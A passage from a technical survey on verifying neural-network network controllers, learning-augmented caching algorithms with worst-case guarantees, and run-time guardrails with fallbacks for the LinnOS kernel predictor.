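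A stricter measure is the share of decisions with a proof for all 50 pieces. For Canopy, this share was 50% to 66% at high delay, 62% to 71% at low delay and 44% to 70% for input robustness. For Orca, fewer than 5% of decisions had a complete proof of input robustness.

Even after training for a property, Canopy lacked a complete proof for between 29% and 56% of decisions. Some of those decisions probably satisfied the property anyway, since intervals are loose. The successful proofs allowed only delay to vary and kept throughput, loss and the other inputs at the values the controller had just measured. A certificate therefore doesn't cover the same delay combined with a different loss rate, and the whole set covers only the situations that arose in the tests. Canopy has much better provable behaviour than Orca, but an operator couldn't call it certified.

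Canopy lost little performance compared with Orca. Its 95th-percentile delay was 7% to 38% lower than Orca's on links with small queues and 29% to 78% lower on links with large ones. It used slightly more of the link's capacity than Orca where queues were small, but 7.5% less on highly variable links with large queues, because it grows its window only after the queue has drained a long way. Random errors of up to 5% in the delay reading lowered Orca's utilisation by as much as 18%, but lowered utilisation by no more than 2% for the version of Canopy trained for input robustness.

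(In CCLab, by contrast, Canopy had longer queues than Orca even without an attack, so the lower delay may not carry over to every network.)

Raising the verifier's share of the reward from 25% to 75% cut delay by another 42%, but also cut utilisation by 10.1%. Canopy also trained more slowly than Orca, completing 6.2 training rounds a second to Orca's 29.6 when it split each range into five pieces. With ten pieces, the bounds were tighter and delay fell by a further 27%, but utilisation dropped and training slowed to 3.4 rounds a second.

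### Proofs over ranges of states

Most earlier proofs about learned network controllers checked what Zangooei and colleagues call point properties. An engineer picks a state and an action, and the solver checks the controller's behaviour at or close to that state. One such property for Pensieve is that it must not pick 4.3 Mbps when the buffer holds almost no video and throughput is at a chosen low value. Each check is quick but covers very little of the state space, and the engineer has to guess which states might cause trouble. Reinforcement learning also provides no list of correct actions to work from.

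Their system, diffRL, checks symbolic properties, in which the state can be anything in a range and the expected action is left open. It can do this because it compares the policy with itself. For every state x in the range and every permitted change s, it requires

f(π(x), π(x + s)) ≤ d

where π(x) is the action in state x, f measures the difference between the two actions and d is the tolerance.

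In this notation, input robustness to changes of up to ε in every input is the condition

|π(x) − π(x + s)| ≤ d

For monotonicity, only one input may rise, by at most ε, and the others stay fixed. If a rise in that input should never lower the action, the condition is

π(x) − π(x + s) ≤ d

(The paper's general formula takes this difference in the opposite order, but the paper's check of Aurora uses the order given here.) A property of this kind for Pensieve is that higher measured throughput should not lead to a lower bitrate. An engineer can specify this property without knowing the right bitrate in any state.

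The solver receives two copies of the network, one with input x and the other with input x + s. Pensieve chooses the bitrate with the highest score, and solvers handle that choice badly when the winning bitrate isn't fixed in advance. So diffRL runs a separate query for each pair of bitrates that the property forbids. For example, one query checks whether any x and s could make the first copy choose the highest bitrate and the second the lowest. The property holds if and only if none of the forbidden pairs is possible. Pensieve needs only six queries for each monotonicity property and twelve for input robustness.

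The number of questions is small partly because only a change of three or more bitrate levels counted as a violation. Pensieve could respond to a rise in throughput by dropping two levels, from 4.3 to 1.85 Mbps, and still pass.

Zangooei and colleagues gave the solvers ten minutes for each question and varied how much of each input's range they covered. At 60% coverage, they trimmed a fifth of the range from each end. For Pensieve, the solvers settled most questions at 60% and 80% coverage, usually by proving that the property held. At 100%, many more questions timed out, especially those about input robustness. A few violations of the throughput property remained at the end of training.

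### What the counterexamples look like

The most striking counterexample came from CMARS, a learned controller that divides a mobile network's radio capacity among groups of users. In a network with few devices and little traffic, it gave one group 3 of about 30 units of capacity. When the inputs changed by at most 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, which ordinary measurement noise could easily cause, it gave the same group 29 units. In a busier network with 15 levels of allocation, a small change in the inputs cut a group's share from 9 units to 1.

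Zangooei and colleagues think the training data underrepresented some of these situations. They suggest adding such cases to training, though experience with retraining Sage suggests this can damage behaviour in other situations.

Each of the three properties tested for Aurora requires that a small change in the readings not turn a clear increase in the sending rate into a clear decrease. The changes are better packet delivery, lower delay and small errors in every input. All three solvers proved all three properties at 70% coverage. At full coverage, one solver found violations of all three properties and the other two ran out of time.

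The proofs at 70% cover only about 4% of all possible input combinations, because this version of Aurora has nine inputs and the proofs keep 70% of the range of each (0.7⁹ ≈ 0.04). If Zangooei and colleagues trimmed the ranges as they did for Pensieve, they also removed the ends of each one. A healthy link has readings at those ends, since every packet arrives and delay is at its minimum. The proofs may therefore exclude the conditions in which a connection would ideally spend most of its time, so an operator should check which states a certificate covers before considering how many.

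Zangooei and colleagues checked a retrained version of Aurora whose units use the simpler function max(0, x), because many solvers can't handle the smooth function in the original. The retrained version performs about as well, but an operator who wants proofs would have to deploy it instead of the original.

### Smaller networks and repeated checks

Network size had a large effect on how often the solvers timed out. Zangooei and colleagues trained two Pensieve networks, one with about 103,000 weights and one with about 27,000. Both earned nearly the same reward throughout training, but the solvers had about 45% fewer time-outs on the smaller one. For a controller this simple, an operator may be able to make proofs easier by using a smaller network, with almost no loss in performance.

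Greater depth didn't help CMARS either. With 15 levels of allocation, the version with three hidden layers violated the properties more often than the version with two, and it was harder to check. With 30 levels, both versions mostly satisfied the properties, so depth alone doesn't determine whether a version complies.

The choice of solver also mattered. Of the questions settled for the larger Pensieve network, about 60% were settled by only one of the two solvers, while the other timed out. A solver that converts the network into a standard optimisation problem did best on the small CMARS networks, but a different solver found up to 30% more violations on one of the larger ones. Running several solvers is therefore worthwhile, and a time-out in one is weak evidence about whether a property holds.

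A certificate also applies only to one set of weights. Some properties that the solvers proved for an earlier version of Pensieve no longer held after further training. A system like Fugu, which gets new weights every day, would need new proofs every day. This could become a burden, since each hard question takes ten minutes.

### Using proofs to choose a network

Verification can also help an operator choose between networks that look equally good. When Amir, Schapira and Katz trained several copies of Aurora on the same data, the copies earned similar rewards but failed in different ways. Some failed to slow down in poor conditions when recent sending ratios differed by a factor of two or more, while for others, failure depended only on the size of the ratios.

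Amir, Maayan and colleagues (2023), in *Verifying Generalization in Deep Learning*, turned this variation into a selection method. They reasoned that there are many ways to be wrong in unfamiliar conditions but few ways to be right, so networks that agree there are more likely to be right. For each pair of networks, a solver finds the smallest number α such that

|N₁(x) − N₂(x)| ≤ α for every x in the unfamiliar range

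A network's disagreement score is its average α with all the others. Suppose A and B differ by at most 0.1, A and C by 0.9, and B and C by 0.8. Their scores are 0.5, 0.45 and 0.85, so the method removes C first. In the experiments, it removed the quarter of the networks with the highest scores, recalculated the scores and repeated.

They tried this on 16 copies of Aurora that had done well in training, where Aurora started each connection at between 0.3 and 1.5 times the link's capacity. The new conditions had small queues and starting rates of up to 8 times capacity, which causes extreme packet loss. Only 7 of the 16 copies coped. The method removed the other 9, starting with the four worst, and selected the best copy, all without running any of the networks in the new conditions.

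The solver's formal guarantee mattered here. When Amir and colleagues replaced the solver with a faster search that only looks for large disagreements, the search often missed the largest ones, and in most cases the method then kept networks that performed badly.

However, the solver proves only how far the networks agree. Copies trained in the same simulator with the same reward may well share a mistake, and the method would then favour it. If most of the copies failed in the same way, the method could remove the good ones. The results are encouraging, but the hypothesis that agreement predicts good performance has held in a few experiments, and an operator would still need to test the selected network.

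### One decision and a whole connection

The main objection to most of these proofs is that they cover only a single decision. Users care about throughput and delay over hundreds of round trips, during which each decision affects the controller's next measurements.

The proof for the toy controller leaves much of its behavior open. It allows any cut between 10% and 40%. If the window is three times too large and delay stays in the stated range, the controller needs 3 decisions to correct it with 40% cuts and 11 with 10% cuts. Once delay falls below 0.1, the proof no longer applies, so the window might settle at a good size or keep shrinking until the link is nearly idle.

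Zangooei and colleagues have a partial answer. A property proved for a whole range of states holds at every decision in that range, however the connection reached that state. That is enough for a prohibition, such as never raising the rate when delay is high, even if some of the states could never occur. But the researchers concede that such properties don't guarantee good performance. A network that always gave the same output would satisfy both input robustness and monotonicity.

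A plausible property can even forbid good behaviour. Engineers often want a controller never to send faster when loss rises. Sage's failure on a link with random losses is compatible with that rule, because Sage sent too little. Hè and colleagues' correction, which speeds Sage up when loss jumps but delay stays low, would probably violate it.

Proving something about throughput requires a model of the link as well as the neural network. Yang and colleagues leave such properties to later work because these models usually need strong assumptions. The whiRL 2.0 proofs cover the feedback loop, but with a very simple model. Each new state must contain the previous measurements shifted back by one place, and the newest measurement can be any value that counts as excellent, or as poor. The model leaves out capacity, queue size and competing traffic, so the proofs apply to many links but can't give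 a figure for throughput. They also assume that conditions stay excellent while Aurora speeds up, which can't last on a real link.

Researchers have made more progress verifying hand-written controllers, whose rules are short enough to analyse together with a simplified link. In *Toward Formally Verifying Congestion Control Behavior* (2021), Arun and colleagues modelled a path whose delays can vary within limits and used a solver to search for patterns of delay that would make controllers such as BBR fail.

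*Starvation in End-to-End Congestion Control*, by Arun, Alizadeh and Balakrishnan, proves that a family of hand-designed controllers meant to keep queues short, including BBR, can't always avoid starving one of two connections that share a link. These controllers settle into a narrow range of delay and infer congestion from small differences within it. If delay also varies for other reasons by more than twice the width of that range, one sender can respond to the variation as if it were congestion and keep yielding bandwidth to the other. The proof concerns how a controller behaves once it settles, so a neural network that settled in the same way would have the same problem.

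Hand-written controllers also often violate the properties that researchers set for neural networks. Chaudhary and colleagues turned whiRL's requirements into rules for single decisions and checked them against logs of BBR and CUBIC. The rules applied to between 0.1% and 7% of the logged decisions, and the two controllers followed them in only 29% to 43% of those cases. The learned controllers varied far more. One retrained version of Aurora always followed the rules, and another followed them at most 3% of the time. The original Aurora followed them every time on the training traces but only 5% of the time on the test traces.

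These counts come from logs, not proofs, and don't necessarily mean that BBR was at fault. BBR is designed to slow down from time to time to let queues drain, so a rule against slowing down on a healthy link would count this normal behavior as an error.

Chaudhary and colleagues therefore tried deriving the rules from the heuristics. Their program, SpecTRA, looks for groups of similar situations in which the logged heuristics avoided some of the available actions, and turns each group into a rule for the neural network. One of its rules for video streaming allows only the two lowest bitrates when the buffer holds 4 to 5 seconds of video and recent downloads were slow. The rules for congestion control covered at least 74% of the logged decisions, far more than whiRL's did, but even BBR and CUBIC followed them only 75% to 82% of the time. Chaudhary and colleagues call their rules guidance rather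 than strict requirements, because a learned controller can outperform the old heuristics only if it sometimes departs from them.

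## Caching with learned predictions: worst-case guarantees by design

Proofs about a neural network get harder as the network grows, and they no longer apply when its weights change. A system can have a guarantee without such proofs if the network supplies only a prediction, such as the time of the next request for a cached item, and an ordinary algorithm decides how much to rely on it. A well-designed algorithm has a worst-case performance bound that holds for every possible prediction, including those of a broken model. Researchers call such designs algorithms with predictions, or learning-augmented algorithms.

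The limit compares the algorithm's cost on a sequence of events σ, written ALG(σ), with OPT(σ), the lowest cost possible if σ were known in advance. The competitive ratio is the largest value of ALG(σ) ÷ OPT(σ) over all possible sequences. A proof of a competitive ratio covers every sequence, unlike a search such as ReGuard's.

The consistency of an algorithm with predictions is its competitive ratio when the predictions are right, and its robustness is its competitive ratio when they are arbitrarily wrong. Lower is better for both, so a robustness of 3 is a stronger guarantee than a robustness of 10.

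### When to switch off an idle server

Kumar, Purohit and Svitkina (2024) proved one of the simplest theorems of this kind in *Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions*, which first appeared in 2018. Suppose an idle server costs 1 a day to keep running, while switching it off and restarting it later costs 10. Nobody knows when the next job will arrive. If no job arrives for x days, the lowest possible cost is the smaller of x and 10. Computer scientists call this the ski rental problem, after a skier who can rent skis for 1 a day or buy them for 10 without knowing how long the season will last.

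Without a prediction, a sensible rule is to keep the server on until its running cost nearly equals the switching cost. A server that runs for nine days and shuts down at the start of the tenth costs at most 19, compared with a best possible cost of 10. The ratio of this rule's cost to the best possible cost is always below 2, and no deterministic rule (one that makes no random choices) has a better guarantee for all switching costs.

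Suppose a model predicts how long the server will be idle. The simplest policy switches the server off at once if the prediction is 10 days or more, and otherwise leaves it on. This is optimal when the prediction is right. But if the model predicts 3 days and the server stays idle for 1,000, the cost is 1,000 instead of 10, and the ratio grows without limit as the idle period gets longer.

Kumar and colleagues' rule hedges in both directions. It has a parameter L between 0 and 1, and smaller values mean more trust in the model. If switching costs b, the rule is:

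- if the predicted idle time is b days or more, switch off at the start of day L × b
- if it is shorter, switch off at the start of day b ÷ L

The rule rounds both days up to whole numbers. Its consistency is 1 + L and its worst-case robustness is 1 + 1/L. With b = 10 and L = 0.5, it switches off on day 5 or day 20, and the two bounds are 1.5 and 3.

| Predicted idle time | Actual idle time | Cost of the rule | Best possible cost | Ratio |
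|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days or more | 30 days | 4 + 10 = 14 | 10 | 1.4 |
| under 10 days | 8 days | 8 | 8 | 1.0 |
| 10 days or more | 5 days | 4 + 10 = 14 | 5 | 2.8 |
| under 10 days | 30 days | 19 + 10 = 29 | 10 | 2.9 |

The ratios are below 1.5 in the first two rows, where the predictions are right, and below 3 in the last two, where the predictions are wrong in the most damaging way. They fall just short of these bounds because the rule acts at the start of the day. If it waited until the end of days 5 and 20, the costs would be 15 and 30, and the ratios would be exactly 1.5 and 3.

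No deterministic rule can keep the robustness of 3 and improve on the 1.5, as a condition in *Decision-Theoretic Approaches for Improved Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025) shows. Treat time as continuous and suppose a rule switches the server off at time T. If a job arrives just after an early switch, the rule's cost is T + 10 when T would have been enough, so a ratio of at most 3 requires T to be at least 5. If no job ever arrives, the cost is T + 10 instead of 10, so T can be at most 20. Any rule with a robustness of 3 therefore waits at least 5 days before switching off, however confident the model is, and if no job arrives its cost is at least 15 instead of 10.

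*Optimal Robustness-Consistency Trade-offs for Learning-Augmented Online Algorithms* (Wei and Zhang, 2020) proved that Kumar and colleagues' trade-off is the best possible. An operator who wants a consistency of 1.1 must accept a worst-case robustness of 11. The same limit appears in *Learning-Augmented Algorithms for Online Vertex Cover* (2026), because choosing between renting and buying is a special case of online vertex cover.

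Most predictions are neither perfect nor hopeless. If η is the error in days, the rule's ratio is also at most

(1 + L) + η ÷ ((1 − L) × OPT)

When the model predicts 9 days and the server is idle for 12, this comes to 1.5 + 3 ÷ (0.5 × 10) = 2.1. The actual ratio is 1.2, since the rule's cost is 12 and the lowest possible cost is 10.

These proofs are written by hand rather than machine-checked, and they can contain mistakes. The 2018 version of the paper gave a slightly too strong bound for a variant that picks the switching day at random, and the later version corrects it.

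### Choosing what to evict

A cache has room for k items. A request for an item in the cache is a hit. Any other request is a miss, and the cache has to fetch the item and, when full, evict another to make room. The aim is to have as few misses as possible. When all future requests are known, the best rule, which Belady found in 1966, is to evict the item whose next request is furthest away.

Without knowledge of the future, the guarantees are poor. Take k + 1 items and always request the one that the cache has just evicted. A deterministic rule then misses every time, while Belady's rule misses at most once in every k requests. No deterministic rule can therefore have a competitive ratio below k. The common rule LRU, which evicts the least recently used item, has a ratio of exactly k. Rules that make random choices can do better, down to a limit of

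H_k = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/k

as the survey *Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2026) sets out. For a cache of 100 items, the two limits are 100 and about 5.2.

*Competitive caching with machine learned advice* (Lykouris and Vassilvitskii, 2018) showed that a seemingly natural policy, applying Belady's rule to a model's predictions of when each item will next be requested, can perform very badly. Suppose a cache with two slots holds A and C, and the next 100 requests alternate between B and C. The model wrongly predicts that A will be requested before B or C. When B arrives, the cache evicts C to keep A. When C arrives, it evicts B, and the pattern repeats until all 100 requests have missed. The best policy evicts A at the start and misses once, then once more when A is finally requested. The ratio between the two policies' misses grows without limit as the run of B and C gets longer.

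The obvious repair, evicting any item that hasn't been requested again by its predicted time, also fails. If the predictions for the popular items are all slightly early, the cache evicts those items as overdue and keeps an item that nobody needs.

### Combining predictions with marking

Lykouris and Vassilvitskii's solution starts from an older randomised rule called Marker. Marker works in phases and marks each item when a request for it arrives. On a miss, it evicts a random unmarked item. If every cached item is marked, it first clears the marks and starts a new phase. In the example above, B and C would soon both be marked, and Marker would have to evict A. Its competitive ratio is 2H_k − 1, or about 9.4 for a cache that holds 100 items.

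Predictive Marker uses predictions to choose which unmarked item to evict. The proof of its worst-case guarantee relies on the number of clean items, which are items requested in the current phase but not in the previous one. Two successive phases include requests for k distinct items in the first phase and all the clean items in the second. If the second phase has c clean items, a cache with k slots must therefore miss at least c times over the two phases. Each phase belongs to two such pairs, so even the best policy's total misses are at least half the total number of clean items.

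Each clean item starts a chain of evictions by pushing out some item s₁. If s₁ returns in the same phase, it pushes out s₂, and so on. Predictive Marker follows the predictions until a chain reaches H_k evictions, then evicts unmarked items at random. The random stage adds at most H_k evictions on average, so the average chain has at most 2H_k. There are at most two chains for each miss of the best policy, which gives a worst-case robustness of 4H_k.

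Good predictions keep the chains short. The algorithm evicts s₁ first because its predicted return is the latest, yet in a long chain s₁ returns first. The items come back in exactly the opposite order to the predicted one, and the total error this requires grows with the square of the chain's length. A chain of ten such evictions needs a combined error of at least 20 positions in the request sequence. If ε is the total error divided by the best policy's misses, the competitive ratio is at most

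2 × min(1 + 2√(5ε), 2H_k)

(A corollary in the paper gives a smaller constant in front of the square root, which doesn't seem to follow from the theorem.)

With perfect predictions the bound is 2 rather than 1, because marking protects every recently requested item, including those that nobody will request again. For a cache of 100 items, the bound reaches its ceiling of about 20.7 once ε passes 4.4. That is a small error when hundreds of other requests may come between two requests for the same item, so in practice often only the ceiling applies. *Near-Optimal Bounds for Online Caching with Machine Learned Advice* (Rohatgi, 2019) improves on this with an algorithm whose ratio grows only with the logarithm of the error. *Online Algorithms with Unreliable Guidance* (2026) gives a simpler variant that tosses a weighted coin at each eviction to choose between the suggested item and a random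 unmarked one.

### Following the better of two policies

Lykouris and Vassilvitskii also describe a method that needs no new eviction rule. The system simulates two policies at once, such as blind trust in the predictions and LRU, and counts the misses each would have had. The real cache follows the first policy until its count is double the second's, then follows the second until the reverse happens. For example, if blind trust has 200 misses and LRU has 100, the cache switches to LRU. It switches back only if LRU's count later reaches double that of blind trust, such as 600 misses to 300.

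After a switch between policies, the cache still holds some of the old policy's items. It can fetch the new policy's items as requests for them arrive, and each item causes at most one extra miss. Lykouris and Vassilvitskii proved that the total number of misses, including these extra ones, is never more than nine times the better policy's total.

*Better and Simpler Learning-Augmented Online Caching* (Wei, 2020) reduced the factor to 2 and showed that combining blind trust in the predictions with LRU is optimal among deterministic algorithms. The combined algorithm has a consistency of 2 and a worst-case robustness of 2k, but it responds slowly to bad predictions. If LRU is itself doing badly, the learned policy can make many mistakes before it performs twice as badly as LRU.

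### Cheaper protection

Consistency and worst-case robustness conflict much less in caching than in the idle-server problem. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Learning-Augmented Caching Efficiently without Compromising 1-Consistency*, present GUARD, which has a consistency of 1 and a worst-case robustness of 2H_k + 2. The conflict is probably milder because a bad eviction is soon detected and affects only one slot, whereas switching off a server is a single decision that can't be corrected.

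GUARD follows the predictions until it detects a mistake. At the start of each phase, it labels every item in the cache as old, and the phase ends once every old item has been requested or evicted. If an item evicted during the phase is requested again before the phase ends, a prediction must have been wrong, because with correct predictions all the remaining old items would have been requested first. GUARD then evicts a random old item that has not yet been requested in the phase, and protects the returning item from eviction until the next phase.

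In the example with A, B and C, GUARD makes the same first mistake and evicts C to make room for B. When C returns, A is the only old item that has not been requested yet, so GUARD evicts A. The other 98 requests are hits. Including A's eventual return, GUARD has three misses and the best policy has two.

Chen and colleagues tested GUARD on memory traces from 13 standard benchmark programs. The table gives average misses as a multiple of the minimum possible. PLECO and POPU are simple statistical predictors, LRB uses decision trees, and Parrot is a neural network that imitates Belady's rule. The third column shows results for following the better policy, with Marker as the alternative.

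| Predictor | Blind trust | Better of two policies | GUARD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLECO | 1.404 | 1.294 | 1.226 |
| POPU | 1.261 | 1.233 | 1.203 |
| LRB | 1.281 | 1.259 | 1.171 |
| Parrot | 1.363 | 1.315 | 1.338 |

LRU and Marker, which use no predictions, had 47.8% and 39.4% more misses than the best policy, while GUARD with LRB had 17% more. With all four predictors, GUARD also did better than blindly following the predictions, which makes sense because real predictors often make mistakes. The protection therefore improved ordinary performance as well as the worst case.

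The results were less clear on two other datasets, which record check-ins on the former social network BrightKite and trips on New York's Citi Bike scheme. With PLECO, GUARD's multiples were 1.303 and 1.900. Lykouris and Vassilvitskii had measured 1.280 and 1.859 for plain LRU on the same datasets. The two papers' figures for blind trust differ slightly, so the comparison is rough, but it shows no sign that GUARD beat LRU with PLECO. GUARD did better with POPU, at 1.198 and 1.693.

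GUARD adds only a small, fixed amount of work to each request, not counting the time needed to run the predictor. A neural network predictor like Parrot would be far too slow for a processor's cache.

Slower caches leave more time for predictions. *Toward Robust and Efficient ML-Based GPU Caching for Modern Inference* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies the caches where language-model servers keep intermediate results from earlier text to avoid recomputing them when a conversation continues. Producing the first word of an answer takes hundreds of milliseconds or more, while the paper's decision-tree predictor can rank 10,000 items in under 10 milliseconds. GUARD doesn't suit these caches, because items that share earlier text depend on one another and the server can't evict them in arbitrary order.

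LARU is a modified LRU. It starts each phase with every item as a candidate for eviction and evicts the one whose next request is predicted to come latest. If an item evicted this way is requested again in the same phase, LARU makes one ordinary LRU eviction and then halves the number of candidates, keeping those that have gone unused the longest. After enough mistakes, only one candidate remains and LARU behaves exactly like LRU. HALP, which Google built for YouTube's delivery network, instead always has the model choose among four candidates picked by LRU, which is safe but wastes good predictions.

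On one company's conversation logs, LARU reduced the 99th-percentile wait for the first word by between 13.5% and 28.3% compared with LRU. On a synthetic workload the reduction was between 6.0% and 10.7%, but that workload had only 1,817 requests, so the 99th percentile depends on about 18 of them. Chen and colleagues also replaced some predictions with ones that reversed the true order. Even at modest error rates, the hit rate from blindly following the predictions fell towards zero, while LARU's declined gradually.

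LARU's theorem is weaker than these results suggest. It guarantees a consistency of 1 and a worst-case robustness of a constant times k, which is the same kind of bound as LRU's. This doesn't prove that LARU stays close to LRU when predictions are bad, because two algorithms with the same worst-case ratio can perform very differently on the same trace. The evidence that it does comes from the experiments.

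Researchers are still improving the bounds. *Towards Optimal Robustness in Learning-Augmented Paging* (2026) describes an algorithm with a consistency of 1 and a worst-case robustness close to H_k, the lowest that any algorithm can have.

### What a ratio of 12 permits

For a cache of 100 items, GUARD's worst-case robustness is about 12.4. If the best policy would miss 10% of requests, the guarantee allows GUARD to miss 124%, so it sets no real limit. The guarantee is useful only if the best policy misses fewer than about 8% of requests, or about 3% for a cache of a million items. LRU's guarantee for a cache of 100 items is useful only if the best policy misses fewer than 1%.

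Caching rules usually perform far better than these worst-case limits. Lykouris and Vassilvitskii found that LRU had 1.859 times the minimum possible number of misses on the Citi Bike data with 100 slots, where the worst-case bound is 100 times. Marker has a much better guarantee than LRU but did slightly worse on both of their datasets. They concede that almost any reasonable strategy achieves a worst-case ratio of about k, the number of slots, so the ratio can't be used to distinguish rules that work well in practice from those that don't.

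"Competitive Caching with Machine Learned Advice" tests a version of Predictive Marker that never switches to random evictions. This version beat LRU by 1% on BrightKite and nearly 3% on Citi Bike, but without the switch its worst-case robustness is k, not the 4H_k of the paper's main theorem.

The guarantee that compares the cache with a policy already in use may be more useful to an operator. On the Citi Bike data, twice LRU's misses would be about 3.7 times the minimum possible, much less than the factor of 12.4 that GUARD's theorem allows. An operator can also understand a limit of twice the current policy's misses without knowing what an optimal policy would have done. However, the system has to simulate LRU alongside the real cache, which is a burden when the cache has a complicated index.

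Systems researchers often measure robustness by testing instead. *Learning-Augmented Heuristics* (2026) tunes a simple eviction rule with learned parameters, tests it on 1,035 recorded workloads, and reports the worst result and the 10th percentile as well as the average. These results are much closer to what an operator will see than the theorem's limit, which may be loose. But they cover only workloads that resemble the recordings, while the theorem also covers workloads that nobody has recorded yet.

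The theorems also depend on assumptions that real caches can break. The theorems count all misses equally, although some items take far longer to fetch than others. GUARD's bound, like Marker's, holds on average over the algorithm's random choices. Lykouris and Vassilvitskii also assume that the sequence of requests is fixed in advance and doesn't depend on what the cache does. A hostile program that shares the cache could measure how long its requests take, work out which items the cache has evicted, and then request those items. Even without an attacker, the cache can affect later requests, because people who get a faster answer from a language model may send their next question sooner.

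This last assumption is at least a fair approximation for a cache, but not for most of the controllers in the earlier sections, whose actions change what they measure next. None of the work on Pensieve, Gelato, Aurora or Sage includes a comparable theorem. Lykouris and Vassilvitskii note that following the better of two policies works beyond caching wherever the penalty for moving from one policy's state to the other's is bounded. A cache can make that move with at most k extra misses. A sender that has already flooded a shared link can't take the packets back, and some of the harm is to other people's connections.

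## Storage prediction in the operating-system kernel: run-time checks and fallback

Where no theorem limits the damage from bad predictions, an operator can still use run-time guardrails. When a check fails, these guardrails often switch to a trusted heuristic, called the fallback. Researchers have tried this on LinnOS, a version of Linux that predicts how quickly a storage drive will answer each read.

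### A prediction for every read

A solid-state drive usually completes a read in well under a millisecond, but occasionally takes many times longer. Reads sometimes have to wait while the drive does background work, such as reclaiming space from deleted data or emptying its write buffer. The operating system can't see this work. Data centres often keep three copies of each block on different drives. Many applications therefore use hedging: if a read takes longer than 95% of reads normally do, the application sends a duplicate to another drive and uses whichever result arrives first. Hedging works fairly well, but the application has to wait before sending the duplicate, and the duplicates add load.

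In *LinnOS*, Hao, Toksoz and colleagues (2020) tried to predict which reads would be slow. The application marks a read as urgent, and a neural network in the kernel classifies it as fast or slow. If the prediction is fast, the kernel passes the read to the drive. Otherwise, it revokes the read and returns an error code, and the application tries another drive that holds a copy of the data. The last drive tried always accepts the read.

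The network uses three kinds of input: the amount of data waiting at the drive, how long each of the last four completed requests took, and the amount that was waiting when each of those requests arrived. If recent requests were slow although little else was waiting, the drive is probably busy with housekeeping. Hao and colleagues split each number into decimal digits, three for an amount and four for a time in microseconds, so the network receives 3 + 4 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 31 digits. It has one hidden layer of 256 units and two outputs. Its 8,706 weights take up 68 kilobytes, and a prediction takes 4 to 6 microseconds.

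LinnOS sets the threshold for a "slow" read separately for each drive and workload. A program simulates a million reads with different thresholds and picks the threshold that saves the most time. In the tests, the slowest 1.5% to 28% of reads counted as slow, depending on the drive and workload.

The network can make two kinds of mistake. In a false submit, it predicts a fast read but the drive is slow, and the read has to wait there. In a false revoke, it rejects a read that would have been fast, which adds only about 15 microseconds of delay if another drive is free. Hao and colleagues therefore trained the network to avoid false submits. This lowered the false-submit rate from between 1.3% and 10.8% to between 0.7% and 5.7%, but raised the false-revoke rate to between 2.8% and 9.7%.

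LinnOS was tested by replaying recordings from Microsoft's servers on two groups of three drives. On its own, LinnOS cut the average read time by 0.3% to 62.3% compared with ordinary hedging. With hedging added to catch the remaining false submits, the reduction was 9.6% to 79.6%. LinnOS also beat a hand-written rule that used similar information and took several weeks to tune. But when the rule was tuned separately for ten-minute slices of the recordings, the rule sometimes beat LinnOS without hedging by up to 20% at the 95th percentile.

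Those gains were measured on 2020 drives. The six microseconds the network adds are a small part of an 80-microsecond read, but Hao and colleagues warn that the delay could become a problem as read times approach 10 microseconds. The network can also become outdated when the workload changes. If the best threshold falls from 5 milliseconds to 3, LinnOS keeps classifying 4-millisecond reads as fast until someone retrains it. On the Microsoft recordings, the threshold moved by at most five percentiles over 15 hours, so retraining would seldom have been urgent.

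### The guardrail test

Saxena and colleagues used LinnOS to demonstrate their guardrails in 2025. In their test, LinnOS failed to predict slow reads accurately and performance suffered. They added a guardrail that, in plain pseudocode, works like this:

```
trigger:  every 1 second
rule:     false submits must be at most 5%
action:   if the rule is broken, stop using the model
```

The change to LinnOS was small. According to Saxena and colleagues' conference slides, the LinnOS code records the false-submit rate in a shared store and checks a switch there before using a prediction. When the guardrail turns the switch off, the kernel returns to its default behaviour.

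The published evidence is limited. A chart plots the moving average of read times with and without the guardrail, on an axis marked from 50 to 200 microseconds. With the guardrail, the average drops after the trigger. Saxena and colleagues don't name the workload or give the average before and after, so the chart suggests that the guardrail reduces read times but gives little idea of the size of the reduction.

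It's also unclear why the average fell. Turning off the model doesn't avoid slow reads, because the kernel's default is to submit every read to the drive the application chose. The improvement may have come from the time saved on predictions and on reads that the model had needlessly sent elsewhere.

The 5% limit also ignores how the fallback would perform. If 28% of a drive's reads are slow, a model that wrongly submits 6% of reads breaks the rule, although switching it off would let through all 28%. A model could also miss every slow read and still comply on a drive where only 1.5% of reads are slow. Hao and colleagues measured false-submit rates as high as 5.7%, so this guardrail might have disabled LinnOS on one of the workloads where they reported a gain.

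This kind of live check cannot detect false revokes, because the kernel never submits a revoked read and so cannot measure how long it would have taken. If the model broke and predicted "slow" every time, the kernel would revoke every urgent read at the first two drives, and the false-submit rate would be zero. An operator would need to add a second guardrail that limits the share of revoked reads, or submit a small random sample of those reads to measure how long they take.

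### Six properties and four actions

Saxena and colleagues want to let kernel developers state such checks for any learned policy. They list six properties, which concern the model's inputs, its outputs or the behaviour of the whole system.

| Property | What must hold | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar inputs | Inputs stay within the training distribution | The range and quartiles of each input match the training data |
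| Stable decisions | Similar inputs lead to similar outputs | A noisy measurement doesn't change a sending rate much |
| Legal outputs | The system can carry out the decision | A memory allocation fits in the memory available |
| Decision quality | The policy performs well enough | A cache gets more hits than it would by evicting items at random |
| Overhead | The gains exceed the cost of running the model | Better decisions save more time than predictions take |
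| Fairness and liveness | General goals of the system still hold | No task that is ready to run waits more than 100 milliseconds |

These properties differ greatly in how hard they are to check. The kernel can check that an output is legal with one comparison before acting on it. Checking stability at every decision requires running the model again on a slightly altered input, which for LinnOS would add another 4 to 6 microseconds. Decision quality is the hardest to check. The slides suggest checking every ten seconds that the model is doing better than the baseline, but the baseline's performance is unknown because it isn't running. A system could simulate the baseline, as some caches do with LRU, or let it handle a random share of the requests, much as Puffer assigned viewers to different controllers.

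A guardrail can respond to a broken rule in four ways. It can report the violation, which gives engineers a record of the inputs but doesn't fix the problem. It can replace the policy with the fallback. It can start retraining on newer data, which Saxena and colleagues expect to happen offline and therefore slowly. Or it can deprioritise or stop other work, as Linux does when it kills a program because memory has run out. Saxena and colleagues consider this drastic and recommend it only when no fallback will help.

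The specification defines each check separately from its timing, so a developer can change either without rewriting the other. A check can run every second on a timer, or whenever the kernel calls a particular function. Saxena and colleagues suggest starting with loose limits where the right value is unclear, then tightening them as developers learn how the system normally behaves.

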